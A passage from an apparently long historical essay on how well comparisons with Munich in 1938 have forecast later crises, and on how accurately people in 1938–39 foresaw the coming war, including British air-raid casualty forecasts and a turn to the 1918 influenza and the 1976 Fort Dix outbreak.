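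These eight cases are not a random sample, so the share that favours the analogy is not a reliable hit rate. People remember these cases partly because wars followed, and nobody has compiled the many other occasions on which someone mentioned Munich.

### Why acting on a warning removes the test

Truman warned that a wider war would follow if the United States let North Korea take the South. The United States resisted, and no world war followed. That outcome is consistent with both his supporters' view that resistance prevented one and sceptics' view that none was coming. The same is true of the warning about Kuwait. Forecasting competitions usually cancel a conditional question when its condition is not met, and under that rule neither warning would be scored.

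If a government acts on a warning and things go badly, the speaker can still say that the government acted too late or too weakly. So as long as somebody follows the advice, the speaker can defend the warning whether the outcome is good or bad.

Acting on a warning can still show that its premise was false. In August 2002 Richard Perle, who chaired a board advising the Pentagon, argued that Saddam Hussein would become more dangerous as he expanded his arsenal. Perle conceded that a strike on Hitler at the time of Munich would have meant immediate war, but said of the war that did come, "Later was much worse." The 2003 invasion made it impossible to find out what Saddam would have done if left alone. But Perle's forecast depended on a growing arsenal, and the invasion revealed, as Record notes, that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons after the Gulf War and had no nuclear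 weapons programme.

The warning about Iran is harder to judge because governments neither followed Netanyahu's advice nor refused it. In November 2006, when he was Israel's opposition leader, he said that it was 1938 and Iran was Germany. War followed the 1938 crisis within a year, but Iran still had no nuclear weapon nearly nineteen years after his speech, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Sabotage, sanctions and the 2015 deal may well have delayed one, so this doesn't show that the danger was imaginary. But the analogy was a poor guide to the timing and to which leader mattered. Hitler's counterpart in it was Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, but Record pointed out in 2008 that the supreme leader would make any decision for war. Ahmadinejad left office in 2013 at the end of his term.

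The best evidence comes from cases where a government refused the advice, or took it and then reversed course. These cases are biased too, because governments are more likely to refuse a warning when they find it weak or when resistance looks likely to require great sacrifice.

### Suez, where the forecast was specific

Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president, nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956. On August 27, Eden (1956) told the American president in *Message from Anthony Eden to Dwight D. Eisenhower on the Suez Crisis* that Britain and France were continuing their military preparations. On September 6 he sent Eisenhower an unusually precise forecast. He wrote that Hitler had built up his position step by step, starting with the Rhineland, and that seizing the canal was Nasser's opening move. If it succeeded, Eden warned, Nasser would have the prestige to start officers' revolutions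 in Saudi Arabia, Jordan, Syria and Iraq, and could then bring their oil under Egyptian leadership and deny it to Western Europe.

Two days later, Eisenhower complained of Eden's "apparent fixation" that delay might bring catastrophe, in a note that appears in the U.S. Department of State's *U.S. Involvement in the Suez Committee; the Anderson Mission to Saudi Arabia*. Early that month, in *Message From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Eden*, Eisenhower had predicted that the united opinion of the canal's users would put pressure on Nasser he could "scarcely ignore". Nasser rejected the users' plan about a week later. Eisenhower also expected Arabs to rally to Nasser if the West resorted to force too soon, according to a letter on the History Learning Site.

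Israel attacked on October 29, British and French troops landed a week later, and American financial pressure stopped them almost at once. The U.S. Department of State's *Referral of the Middle East Item to the U.N. General Assembly* dates Britain and France's decision to withdraw to between November 7 and December 4.

Some of what Eden feared did happen. Syria merged with Egypt in February 1958, and officers overthrew Iraq's monarchy that July. But Iraq's new ruler soon became Nasser's rival, Syria broke away in 1961, and the Jordanian and Saudi monarchies survived. Nasser never controlled the region's oil. The Arab oil embargo came in 1973, three years after his death, with Saudi Arabia in a leading role. Winston Churchill had warned Eisenhower in a letter that a triumph for Nasser would be an even greater triumph for the Soviets (International Churchill Society, 2015). Soviet influence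 in Egypt did grow, until Nasser's successor expelled most of the Soviet advisers in 1972.

Eden was therefore right to expect upheaval but wrong about where it would lead. Suez counts against the comparison, but not conclusively, because Britain and France did not leave Nasser alone. They attacked him and failed, which made him a hero. That attack may have contributed as much to the revolution in Iraq as the seizure of the canal did, in which case the revolution supports Eisenhower's forecast better than Eden's. Time reported that Eden still made the comparison in his memoirs, writing that Nasser "followed Hitler's pattern even to concentration camps".

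In 1954, two years before Suez, Eisenhower cited the failure to stop Hitler, Mussolini and Hirohito in time when he appealed for joint military action in Indochina. Eden, then foreign secretary, opposed it and later took credit for preventing a war. The communists won the northern half of Vietnam, but no country outside Indochina became communist as a result. Both men believed in the lesson of the 1930s, but they could not use it to determine which adversary was comparable to Hitler.

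### Cuba and Vietnam

On October 19, 1962, after American aircraft had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, told President Kennedy that a blockade without an attack was almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich. The comparison was especially hurtful because Kennedy's father had supported appeasement as ambassador in London. LeMay expected a blockade to lead to war and the Soviets to push hard in Berlin if the United States held back.

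Kennedy chose the blockade. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, removed the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. No new crisis over Berlin followed, and in 1963 the two countries agreed to a direct communications link and a partial ban on nuclear tests. LeMay's forecast was wrong, and his advice looks worse now than it did then because the Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons that the Americans didn't know about.

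Cuba is evidence against the version of the Munich lesson that says any concession will bring further demands, since Kennedy made a substantial concession and no further demands followed. But it fits the version that says dictators retreat when they meet resistance. Kennedy cited the 1930s himself, on television on October 22, when he warned that unchecked aggression "ultimately leads to war". He then stopped ships at sea and prepared an invasion while he negotiated, and Khrushchev retreated.

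On July 28, 1965, President Lyndon Johnson said that giving up in Vietnam would not end the conflict, because Munich had taught that "success only feeds the appetite of aggression". He predicted that the fighting would start again in one country after another, and that no nation could ever have the same confidence in an American promise. UMass Boston reproduces his statement.

South Vietnam fell in April 1975. Communists took power in Cambodia the same month and in Laos by the end of the year, so the forecast was right about the nearest neighbours. Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and the Philippines did not come under communist control, and Japan and the NATO countries kept their American alliances. The next wars in the region were between communist states. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978, and China attacked Vietnam two months later.

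Defenders of the war, including Singapore's prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, reply that the ten years of fighting gave the neighbouring countries time to grow richer and defeat their own insurgents. This is a serious reply, because what happened after a withdrawal in 1975 doesn't show what would have happened after one in 1965. Still, the chain of conquests did not continue when the United States left, and Johnson had not said that resistance would be necessary for only ten years. The analogy with 1938 also had a structural weakness. Record argues that Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, was as hard to deter as Hitler but had limited ambitions and only local power.

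Warnings about Soviet and Chinese nuclear weapons are among the clearest cases of rejected warnings that did not come true, although the people who made them did not all cite Munich. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union, and later China, before either acquired the bomb, because they believed its leaders would use it even if it meant their own destruction. Truman and Johnson refused, and both countries got the bomb, but neither has used it in war.

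### Crimea, the best case for the comparison

Russia seized Crimea in early 2014, saying it was protecting Russian speakers. Hillary Clinton, until recently the American secretary of state, likened this justification to Hitler's claims about ethnic Germans in the 1930s. Vladimir Putin's assurances about Ukraine were a closer parallel. Record (1998), in *Perils of Reasoning by Historical Analogy*, recounts that Hitler described the Sudetenland as his last territorial demand in Europe. On March 18, 2014, Putin told his parliament not to believe people who said that other regions would follow Crimea, and he said that Russia did not want to divide Ukraine.

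Fighting began in eastern Ukraine within weeks of Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014. Western governments imposed sanctions on Russia and trained Ukrainian soldiers, but for several years the United States refused to send Ukraine anti-tank missiles. Russia launched a full-scale invasion on February 24, 2022.

This case supports the analogy more than any other in the table. An adversary took territory, gave reassurances, met limited resistance and later tried to take much more. Someone who in 2014 had put the chance of a full invasion within ten years at 40 percent would have a Brier score of 0.36, while a sceptic who had said 5 percent would have a worse score of 0.90. The analogy was less accurate on timing, since German troops entered Prague less than six months after Munich and Russia waited eight years.

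The invasion also has an explanation that doesn't rely on Munich. In 2014 the political scientist John Mearsheimer blamed the crisis on Western efforts to draw Ukraine into NATO and the European Union, and expected trouble if they continued. On that view, more military aid would have brought the invasion sooner. Supporters of either explanation can cite 2022 as confirmation. Finland joined NATO in 2023, more than doubling the alliance's land border with Russia, and Russia did not attack it. This counts somewhat against Mearsheimer's view, though most of the Russian army was busy in Ukraine.

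How often people mention Munich does not help distinguish justified warnings from false alarms. Less than two weeks before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, spoke of a "whiff of Munich". The New Republic responded that someone had been certain to shout "Munich" sooner or later. That was fair, but Wallace's alarm was still justified. If somebody makes the comparison in every crisis, hearing it again should not change a forecaster's estimate.

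After the invasion, the warning became conditional again. When Henry Kissinger suggested in May 2022 that Ukraine might have to give up territory, Zelensky replied that Kissinger's calendar seemed to show 1938 (quoted in *‘Appeasement’ and the Current Crisis*, Baku Dialogues). Ukraine fought on with Western weapons, so nobody knows what Russia would have done after an easy victory.

### What 1914 predicts

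The usual alternative to the Munich analogy is the outbreak of the First World War. After Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on July 28, 1914, Russia mobilised its army, Germany demanded that it stop, and within a week most of Europe's great powers were at war. On the common reading, governments took steps they thought defensive and alarmed one another into a war that few of them wanted. Some of the Russian ministers who favoured firmness that July reasoned much as people later would from Munich, believing that Russia's retreat in the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09 had encouraged its enemies.

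Jervis turned the two stories into general models in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In the deterrence model, the adversary wants to expand and looks for signs of weakness, so concessions invite more demands and firmness keeps the peace. In the spiral model, the adversary mainly wants security. It sees the other side's weapons and mobilisations as preparations for an attack and responds in kind, so firmness raises the risk of war and reassurance lowers it.

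So the two models predict opposite results from the same act. Suppose a government moves troops to a threatened border. The chances of war below are invented:

| | The adversary wants conquest | The adversary fears attack |
|---|---|---|
| Government sends troops | 20% | 50% |
| Government makes concessions | 70% | 10% |

If q is the chance that the adversary wants conquest, sending troops gives a 50 − 30q percent chance of war and conceding gives a 10 + 60q percent chance. The two are equal when q is 4/9, or about 44 percent, and above that sending troops is safer. Two advisers who agree on every number in the table will give opposite advice if one puts q at 30 percent and the other at 60. Someone who compares the crisis with 1938 or 1914 is mostly stating a view about q, and the evidence for that view has to come from the adversary's aims and behaviour.

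Some adversaries are content with a limited settlement. Record recounts how Britain gave way to the United States between 1896 and 1903 over a border dispute in Venezuela, a canal through Central America and the boundary of Alaska, and gained a friend and later an ally.

Kennedy had written his undergraduate thesis on British appeasement, and in 1962 he read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's new history of how the First World War began. According to his brother Robert, he said during the Cuban missile crisis that he did not want anyone to write a similar book about it called *The Missiles of October*. The 1930s gave him a reason to get the missiles out, and 1914 gave him a reason to go slowly and leave Khrushchev a way to retreat. Using both analogies was probably better than choosing one, though the good outcome may also have owed something to luck.

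The lesson of 1914 is no more certain than the lesson of Munich. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that Germany's leaders had knowingly risked a European war, and even wanted one, to gain dominance. If he was right, Germany was an expansionist power in 1914, as it was in 1938, and reassuring it might not have prevented war.

### The price of missing a Hitler

A defender of the Munich analogy can accept that most warnings that cite it are false alarms and still think it wise to heed them. The Second World War killed about 60 million people. A needless war against a minor dictator kills far fewer, so heeding the warnings might save lives overall even if it led to several needless wars for each Hitler it stopped.

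The events of 1938 give this argument some support. Record judged that the Czechoslovak army, with its border fortifications and British and French help, could probably have defeated a German invasion, and that senior German officers were considering removing Hitler if the democracies stood up to him. Cabinet minutes cited by the Hoover Institution show that Chamberlain and his foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, expected to win a war over Czechoslovakia. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time* challenges the usual view that the leaders were naive and treats concessions as a strategy that may be meant only to postpone a war. By 2008 Record also listed the idea that Britain and France "could have readily stopped Hitler" among the analogy's mistakes.

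In a later article, Record considers Hitler both unappeasable and undeterrable. If he is right, standing firm at Munich would have brought war in 1938, as Perle assumed. This is more awkward for people who say that firmness keeps the peace. They would have to argue instead that an early war would have been smaller, which is much harder to promise the public.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the details. Suppose that a needless war kills 2 million people, and that acting against a real Hitler saves all 60 million. If p is the chance that the adversary is a real Hitler, acting saves lives on average when

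60p > 2(1 − p),

which is true when p is above about 3 percent. If an early war saves only half of the 60 million, p has to exceed about 6 percent. Now add a 5 percent chance that a needless confrontation turns nuclear and kills 200 million people. The average cost of a false alarm rises from 2 to 12 million, and p has to exceed 29 percent. (This leaves out the chance that a confrontation with a real Hitler also turns nuclear, which would raise the threshold further.)

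So the argument is strongest against an adversary without nuclear weapons, and it has been much weaker since 1945. It also needs an estimate of p. History News Network's *Why Most Everyone Gets Munich Wrong* describes a growing academic view that Munich was close to unique. It also quotes the American diplomat George Kennan, who thought that perhaps no episode in modern history had been more misleading. Record thinks that no state since 1945 has posed a threat like Hitler's. If these views are right, p is small in most crises, possibly even below 3 percent.

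The argument from 1938 works much better for measures short of war. Sanctions, a larger army or weapons for a threatened neighbour cost far less than an invasion, so they can be worthwhile even when the comparison is unlikely to hold. They still carry some of the danger of escalation that 1914 suggests. But given how often the comparison has misled people, it makes a better case for arming Ukraine than for invading Iraq.

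### Munich in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, comparisons with 1938 were again common in arguments about Ukraine. Former Czech defence minister Jana Černochová warned against deciding Ukraine's future without Ukraine, as the four powers had done with Czechoslovakia, according to TSN's *У Чехії провели паралель між Україною та Мюнхеном-1938* (2026). Blumenthal made the same point about Putin's proposal to meet Donald Trump and Xi Jinping without Zelensky in an October 23 Guardian column, *The Trump-Putin love story’s next chapter* (2026). Both were comparing procedures, which are indeed alike. Whether such a settlement would lead to another war depends on what Russia wants.

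In *Appeasement Only Invites Aggression*, Sheremeta (2026) asked people who favour giving up Ukrainian land why they think Putin will be satisfied when Hitler was not. It is a good question, but people who expect further demands also need evidence about Putin, and Hitler's behaviour can't provide it.

When the three leaders met in Shenzhen in November, commentators called the meeting a new Yalta, after the 1945 conference of Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin. They also called Trump's policy a new appeasement. OBrien (2026), in *No This Is Not Yalta Mark II Nor Appeasement Mark II*, rejected both labels, arguing that they misrepresent the original events and make the present look more benign than it is. A comparison with Chamberlain can flatter a politician, since it implies a sincere wish for peace.

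On October 31, Applebaum (2026) gave a warning in *Peace* that would be easier to check. She wrote that if Europe and its partners stopped paying for Ukraine's defence, the front line would break sooner or later and the country would collapse into guerrilla war. She gave no date or probability, but she did describe the disaster and how it would come about. The United States had made no new material contribution since January 2025, but other countries had covered the gap, so the condition in her forecast had not been met.

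Commentators were still comparing Iran to 1938 after Trump had gone to war with it. In June 2026, Newman's *Dishonor and war* (2026) accused him of an apparent capitulation after effectively winning, and Watching America's *Trump’s Illusion* (2026) likened Tehran to Munich in 1938. Five months later, Netanyahu told Europeans that they were a target and borrowed Churchill's image of a gong of danger that some countries hear too late (Israelnetz, *Netanjahu warnt Europa vor Iran*, 2026). Twenty years of sanctions, sabotage, negotiation and bombing had not produced an outcome that either he or his critics would accept as settling whether his 2006 warning was right.

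Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, said on November 5 that history clearly shows that appeasement does not bring peace and compromise only invites aggression (高, 2026, *喊話強化全球團結！賴清德：自由民主終將獲勝*). He offered China talks on equal terms while Taiwan modernised its defences. If China never attacks, Lai's supporters will credit those defences, and his critics will say that China was never going to attack.

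## What people expected in 1938 and 1939, and what came

Saying that the present feels like 1938 assumes that people in 1938 felt a catastrophe coming and were right. Opinion polls, market prices and government files survive from those years, so we can compare what people expected with what happened. On the whole, people judged the chance of war much better than they judged what the war would be like.

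### Who thought war was coming

The clearest record of changing expectations comes from the United States, where Gallup asked people three times in the first half of 1939 whether there would be a war between any of the big European countries that year. The figures exclude people with no opinion.

| Date of interviews | Expected a European war in 1939 |
|---|---|
| January 12–17 | 44% |
| March 23–28 | 51% |
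| May 4–9 | 32% |

In the second poll, taken about ten days after German troops entered Prague, a bare majority expected war. Six weeks later, less than four months before war began, two-thirds expected no war that year.

Some of the fall makes sense, because by May there was less of 1939 left for a war to start in. If 44 percent had been one forecaster's probability in January, the passing months alone would have lowered it to about 33 percent by May. But March's 51 percent would have fallen only to about 45 for the same reason, which means that much of the alarm over Prague had worn off.

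The share of people who expect war is also different from the probability they assign to it. Someone who puts the chance of war at 45 percent will answer no when asked whether they expect it, so almost everyone could be worried even if only a third say yes.

The British evidence is thinner and mostly concerns policy. The British Institute of Public Opinion, Gallup's British counterpart, started work in 1937. Mass-Observation, which collected diaries and questionnaires from volunteers, started the same year, according to Gottlieb's *Using Mass-Observation Sources for Rethinking the Study of Appeasement*. The UK Data Service's *British Institute of Public Opinion (Gallup) Polls, 1938-1946* records that only 58 of the institute's polls from 1938 to 1946 survive.

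War seemed closest at the end of September 1938. *Wednesday, 28 September 1938*, part of Airminded's day-by-day account of how British newspapers covered the crisis, quotes the Manchester Guardian's headlines that the fleet would mobilise and that Prague had to accept Germany's terms by two o'clock that afternoon. The Munich agreement followed within two days. Two weeks later, 51 percent of British voters were satisfied with Chamberlain as prime minister, but 72 percent wanted to spend more on rearmament, according to AMSR, an archive of market and social research. Many people apparently welcomed the agreement but did not trust it to last.

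The Independent describes another British poll, which asked what appeasement would achieve. Only 28 percent thought it would lead to enduring peace, and 24 percent thought it brought war nearer by whetting the dictators' appetites. Most of the others answered that appeasement would keep Britain out of war until it had time to rearm. The Independent notes that historians doubt the rigour of these early polls. In one of them, 13 percent said they had travelled in an aeroplane, which seems high for 1937.

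French opinion was similar. In early October 1938, 57 percent supported their government's policy at Munich, but 70 percent said France must resist any further demands from Hitler, according to Time.

Mass-Observation is better evidence of what was on people's minds than of how many held a view. The Historical Association's *About Mass Observation and its archive* reports that most of the questionnaires sent out in 1938 concerned the Munich crisis and the imminence of war, but that they had only 128 contributors.

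### What investors expected

Investors had a stronger reason than poll respondents to judge the danger of war correctly, since a mistake would cost them money. They had misjudged it badly in 1914, when war took the City of London by surprise, even though historians have since explained that war as the result of a series of escalating crises.

Ferguson (2008), in *Earning from History*, argues that the 1930s were different and that investors allowed for a war at least a year, and perhaps three years, before it came. The pound slipped against the dollar from February 1938 to March 1939, and the London price of gold rose by 8 percent between February and December 1938. Gold and dollars were leaving the Bank of England more than a year and a half before the war. The Munich agreement interrupted these movements only briefly. On October 1, 1938, The Economist wrote that most people in the City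 must have seen a "strong possibility" of a war involving Britain.

Some of Ferguson's earlier evidence is weaker. He notes that German bonds began to fall in London almost as soon as Hitler took power in 1933, but investors had another reason to sell them besides the risk of war. *History as Reflected in Capital Markets* (Frey and Kucher, 2000), a study of government bonds traded in Switzerland, attributes the fall between 1933 and 1935 to fears that the Nazis would stop paying Germany's foreign debts. German bonds partly recovered in 1937 and 1938, when the danger of war was growing.

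Frey and Kucher used a statistical procedure to find the months in which bond prices shifted abruptly, and only then looked for events to explain the shifts. They found no abrupt shift at the time of Munich, though monthly figures could easily miss a panic and recovery within a few weeks. They did find one in March 1939, when Germany invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia and German bonds fell 17 percent relative to the others. When Germany invaded Poland in September, German bonds fell another 39 percent on the same measure, and the index of all the bonds fell 26 percent.

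If investors had been certain of war, its outbreak should have made little difference to prices. The 26 percent fall therefore suggests that many still hoped for peace in August 1939. We can't calculate from the fall alone how likely they thought war was, because that also depends on what the bonds would have been worth if peace had become certain. Suppose the index stood at 100 before the invasion and fell to 73.6 after it. The price of 100 implies a 27 percent chance of war if lasting peace would have raised the index to 110, and a 65 percent chance if peace would have raised it to 150. Frey and Kucher also point out that markets often overreact to news, so prices might have dropped even if most traders had expected war.

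Waldenström and Frey (2008), in *Did Nordic Countries Recognize the Gathering Storm of World War II*, found that bond markets in the Nordic countries also registered sudden increases in the risk of war around the main events. Markets therefore did notice the danger, and more steadily than American poll respondents did. But eminent people could still miss it. Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, said in January 1939 that he did not believe war was likely that year. (He had secretly told his staff to prepare for one in 1936, as a precaution.)

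Investors who expected war also had to decide what to buy, and the obvious precedent was the First World War. During that war and its aftermath, British government bonds had lost almost half their real value, while American shares had done well. In October 1938, The Economist therefore suggested that carefully chosen gold-mining shares or American industrial securities might be the best protection. The lesson seemed even stronger because German bombers could reach London but not New York.

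The advice turned out to be bad. Between September 1939 and May 1945, an index of British shares rose by 63 percent, while the main American index rose by 6 percent in sterling. British shares also did better than gold. Governments controlled prices and investment much more tightly in the second war than in the first, and an investor who relied on the example of 1914 could not have allowed for that.

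### Fifty casualties a ton

British officials made a similar mistake about air raids. Their best-known forecast was that bombing would kill 600,000 people in 60 days. In *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of the official history of wartime social policy, Richard Titmuss (1950) traces this forecast to the First World War, when German aircraft and airships dropped about 300 tons of bombs on the British Isles. The bombs caused 4,820 casualties, about 16 a ton, including 1,413 deaths.

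The rate was much higher in crowded London, at 121 casualties a ton in two daytime raids and 52 a ton in 16 night raids. In 1924 the Air Staff, the planners at the head of the Royal Air Force, decided it was fair to assume 50 casualties a ton in densely populated areas, and that a third of these would die.

Sixteen raids were a small sample, and Titmuss shows in his next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*, that the figures from them were poor. The night raids had killed 270 people and injured 818. The Air Staff divided these 1,088 casualties by 21 tons of bombs to get 52 casualties per ton, but the official history of the air war later put the load at about 24.5 tons, which lowers the rate to about 45. British anti-aircraft shells had caused 130 of the casualties, and a rush to a shelter another 28. Without these, the rate falls to about 38. A disaster at a single printing works caused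 123 of the remaining casualties.

The Air Staff's report also contained simple errors. It apparently gave 532 as the number of people injured in the worst raid of the war, on June 13, 1917. According to *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015), the raid injured 432 people and killed 162.

The calculation also depended on the weight of bombs dropped, and estimates of this kept growing. In 1922 Lord Balfour, who chaired the Committee of Imperial Defence, warned of 75 tons a day on London. By 1934 the Air Staff expected up to 150 tons a day in the first weeks of a war. In 1937 they calculated that Germany would soon have 1,710 bombers able to carry 2,250 tons a day, but reduced this to 644 tons to allow for attacks on France, British defences, bad weather and other losses. They added that the Germans might try to drop 3,500 tons in the first 24 hours.

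The same year, officials considering compensation for civilians assumed an attack lasting 60 days, with up to 600,000 people killed and 1.2 million injured. The usual explanation of these numbers is

600 tons × 60 days × 50 casualties = 1.8 million casualties.

This gives the right total, but 600 tons is a round figure. At 644 tons a day, the total would have been about 1.93 million.

Using a fixed rate for 60 days was a mistake in itself. If thousands of tons of bombs fell on London, many people would leave, and each further ton would hit fewer people. But by 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments did not know where the figure of 50 had come from. The Ministry of Health was in no position to dispute it with the Air Staff, so it worked out how many beds the figure implied.

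Officials could check the figure against bombing in the Spanish Civil War. In March 1938, 42 tons of bombs on Barcelona reportedly caused 3,000 casualties, and the Air Raid Precautions Department, which planned civil defence, raised its estimate from 50 to 72 casualties a ton. Around the middle of 1939, the Home Office received figures covering almost all the raids on Barcelona, which worked out to 17.2 casualties a ton. Titmuss could not establish whether everyone who needed this number had seen it.

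Planners therefore had casualty rates ranging from 16 to 121 a ton, depending on which raids they counted, and chose rates well above the bottom of that range. This was reasonable because their job was to prepare for the worst, but other people mistook the worst case for a prediction. The planners also had little other evidence, because the government had been unwilling to pay for research into the effects of high-explosive bombs.

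### What officials did with the forecast

The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds for air-raid casualties. The Home Office considered mass graves and burning bodies in lime, because coffins would have required 20 million square feet of timber a month. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

People also feared gas. In 1938 the Air Raid Precautions Department assumed that a quarter of the bomb load would be gas, though it was unsure whether Germany would use any. By the end of 1937, manufacturers had made 19.5 million containers for gas masks.

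Officials also expected panic. In 1931 a committee planning evacuation saw its task as preventing "a disorderly general flight". Churchill told Parliament in 1934 that continuous bombing would drive at least three or four million people out of London. Before Munich, London's police commissioner asked for 17,000 regular soldiers to control the exodus and prevent panic at stations. In 1938 a group of eminent psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which on the government's figures meant three to four million cases in six months.

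The fear of panic and mental illness had even less evidence behind it than the casualty rate. Titmuss found little support for it in officials' papers beyond instinct and some reports of Londoners crowding into underground stations in 1917–18. Taking shelter from bombs does not prove panic. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry in Barcelona told the Ministry of Health that acute mental illness had not markedly increased there during the civil war.

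The forecast may also have influenced the decision at Munich. Churchill wrote that any minister who thought of quarrelling with Hitler had to picture "frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter" in the capital. Churchill had opposed the agreement and was writing ten years later, but Chamberlain himself told his cabinet that September that he had looked down on London from an aeroplane and wondered how to protect its homes. He could have feared the bombing of London even if he expected Britain to win the war.

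Fear of bombing was probably only one of several reasons. Ferguson lists others, including Britain's lack of reliable allies, the cost of rearming and a public scarred by the First World War. But if the forecast did influence the decision, an analogy with 1917 contributed to an event that people now use as an analogy.

### The attack that came

Titmuss compares the forecasts with the outcome in *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter of the same history.

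| | Forecast before the war | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs on London | About 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | Fewer from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton in large cities | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 |
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in 60 days | 62,464 in the whole war |
| Civilians injured | 1.2 million in 60 days | About 236,000 in the whole war |
| Houses destroyed or beyond repair | At least 500,000 in the first year | 222,000 in the whole war |
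| Other houses damaged | 1 to 2 million in the first year | About 3.5 million in the whole war |

The number of deaths agrees well with a statement to Parliament in Hansard's *Enemy bombing raids*, which gave 57,468 killed up to the end of September 1944. German rockets kept falling for another six months. The forecast for 60 days was therefore nearly ten times the number killed in more than five years.

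The forecast misjudged the deaths per ton of bombs more than the total weight dropped. Germany dropped about 71,000 tons on the United Kingdom during the war, roughly twice the 36,000 tons behind the figure of 1.8 million casualties, but spread them over several years and across the whole country. Each ton that fell on a large city killed four or five people instead of the expected 17.

The panic did not come either. The Spectator (1950), reviewing Titmuss's history, summarised his finding that officials had to coax people to leave the cities. Only 45 percent of the expected number joined the first official evacuation. When the bombing started, psychiatrists' consulting rooms were deserted.

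Officials had given far too little thought to people who would survive the bombing but lose their homes. By June 1941 bombing had made about 2.25 million people homeless, at least for a time. For every civilian killed, 35 were bombed out. For the weight of bombs dropped, damage to houses was greater than planners had expected, though casualties were much lower. Titmuss thought visions of death and panic had obscured the ordinary problem of keeping families and cities going.

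Allied bombing killed hundreds of thousands of people in Germany and Japan, and one raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed about 100,000, so fear of the bomber was not foolish. The British forecast was closer to what happened in those countries than to what happened in Britain, but it was a forecast for Britain in the first two months of the war.

### What few people foresaw

The first winter of the war was quiet in the west. Officials had prepared for an immediate attempt to defeat Britain by bombing, but the mass attacks on London did not start until September 1940. In June 1940, air raids still killed only about 100 British civilians. In December 1939, nearly a third of Britons expected the war to be over by the following Christmas.

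Most people were also unprepared for the defeat of France in six weeks. In June 1939, 83 percent of Americans with an opinion thought that Britain, France and the Soviet Union would beat Germany and Italy. By the end of August the Soviet Union had signed a pact with Germany, and ten months later France had surrendered. Investors were surprised too. Frey and Kucher report that trading in Switzerland stopped during the German offensive, and that when it resumed, French bonds were worth 31 percent less and Belgian bonds 35 percent less. These falls came after nine months of war, so traders had had plenty of time to consider a German attack.

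Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews. People in 1938 knew that the Nazis were persecuting Jews. When pollsters asked Britons about the persecution as a diplomatic problem that October, 73 percent said it was an obstacle to good relations with Germany. On January 30, 1939, Hitler publicly threatened that another world war would bring the annihilation of Europe's Jews. Historians still disagree about when the Nazi leadership decided on mass murder, so although the threat seems unmistakable now, there may have been no settled plan to discover in 1938.

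Even fewer people expected the atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, nearly three months after the Munich Agreement. Within seven years a single aircraft could destroy a city, much as the most frightened writers of the 1930s had imagined, but they could not have foreseen the weapon by studying the air raids of 1917–18.

A person who said in October 1938 that a terrible war was likely within a few years would have been right. If they had described that war using the First World War and a few air raids as a guide, they would probably have been wrong about how it started, who fell first and how most of the victims died. About one in a thousand of the war's 60 million dead were British civilians. British officials had a duty to concentrate on Britain, but their detailed plans gave little idea of the catastrophe as a whole.

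People usually compare the present with 1938 to convey a vague dread, which is a little strange because many people in 1938 had quite a definite idea of what they dreaded. They were right about the danger, though they were wrong about much of what form it would take.

### Useful preparations for a different war

One can partly defend the planners by arguing that the details hardly mattered, because a frightening picture got Britain to prepare. Evacuation saved lives, and even a short move helped. From September 1940 to May 1941, casualties per thousand people in London's outermost metropolitan boroughs were about a third of those in the most central ones. Titmuss thinks the government's protective measures may partly explain why casualties were so much lower than expected.

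If so, the forecast prompted preparations that helped make it wrong, and judging it as though nobody had acted on it would be unfair. But preparations can't explain the whole gap between the forecast and what happened, since British shelters had nothing to do with Germany's decision not to attack at the outbreak of war. Titmuss also blames uncritical use of the evidence from 1917–18, exaggerated ideas about German air power and the lack of research on bombs.

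Preparations also caused harm, including deaths. Deaths from falls and other accidents among elderly people began to rise in 1939, before the heavy bombing, which suggests that the blackout was responsible. About 130 children drowned between 1941 and 1945 in water tanks that the authorities had set up for firefighting. An assessment of the preparations should count these deaths, though they don't show that the blackout or the tanks were mistakes.

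Because officials expected hundreds of thousands of deaths, they ordered burial forms but prepared too little for people who needed a bed, a meal and somewhere to live. In June 1940 two scientists, J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood, used new data on bombs to predict the effects of a raid by 500 aircraft on Coventry, but their forecast still did not mention homelessness. A government publication later said that the raid on the city that November had exactly confirmed their forecast of damage and casualties. Titmuss points out that Germany had sent only 330 bombers, which dropped half the number of bombs the scientists had assumed.

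Some preparations depended much more than others on the details of the forecasts. Moving children out of cities, training rescue parties and finding spare hospital beds would help in almost any kind of air attack. Gas masks would help only against gas, though the government could reasonably buy them as insurance, and soldiers at railway stations would help only if people panicked. An official in 1938 could have sorted the plans without knowing which forecast was right, by asking which would still be useful if the bombs killed a tenth as many people as expected.

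## How the memory of influenza shaped plans for later epidemics

Public health officials compare new outbreaks with the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans, many of them healthy young adults, and at least 20 million people worldwide. In 1976 this comparison led the American government to start vaccinating the whole country against a pandemic that never came. Britain had also planned for an influenza pandemic, but the one that came in 2020 was caused by a coronavirus.

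### An outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976 thousands of recruits arrived at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and many soon had fevers and coughs. Some had A/Victoria, the usual influenza strain that winter. But by February 13, laboratories had found swine influenza, which normally infects pigs, in samples from five soldiers. One of them had died after refusing to go to hospital and going on an overnight hike.

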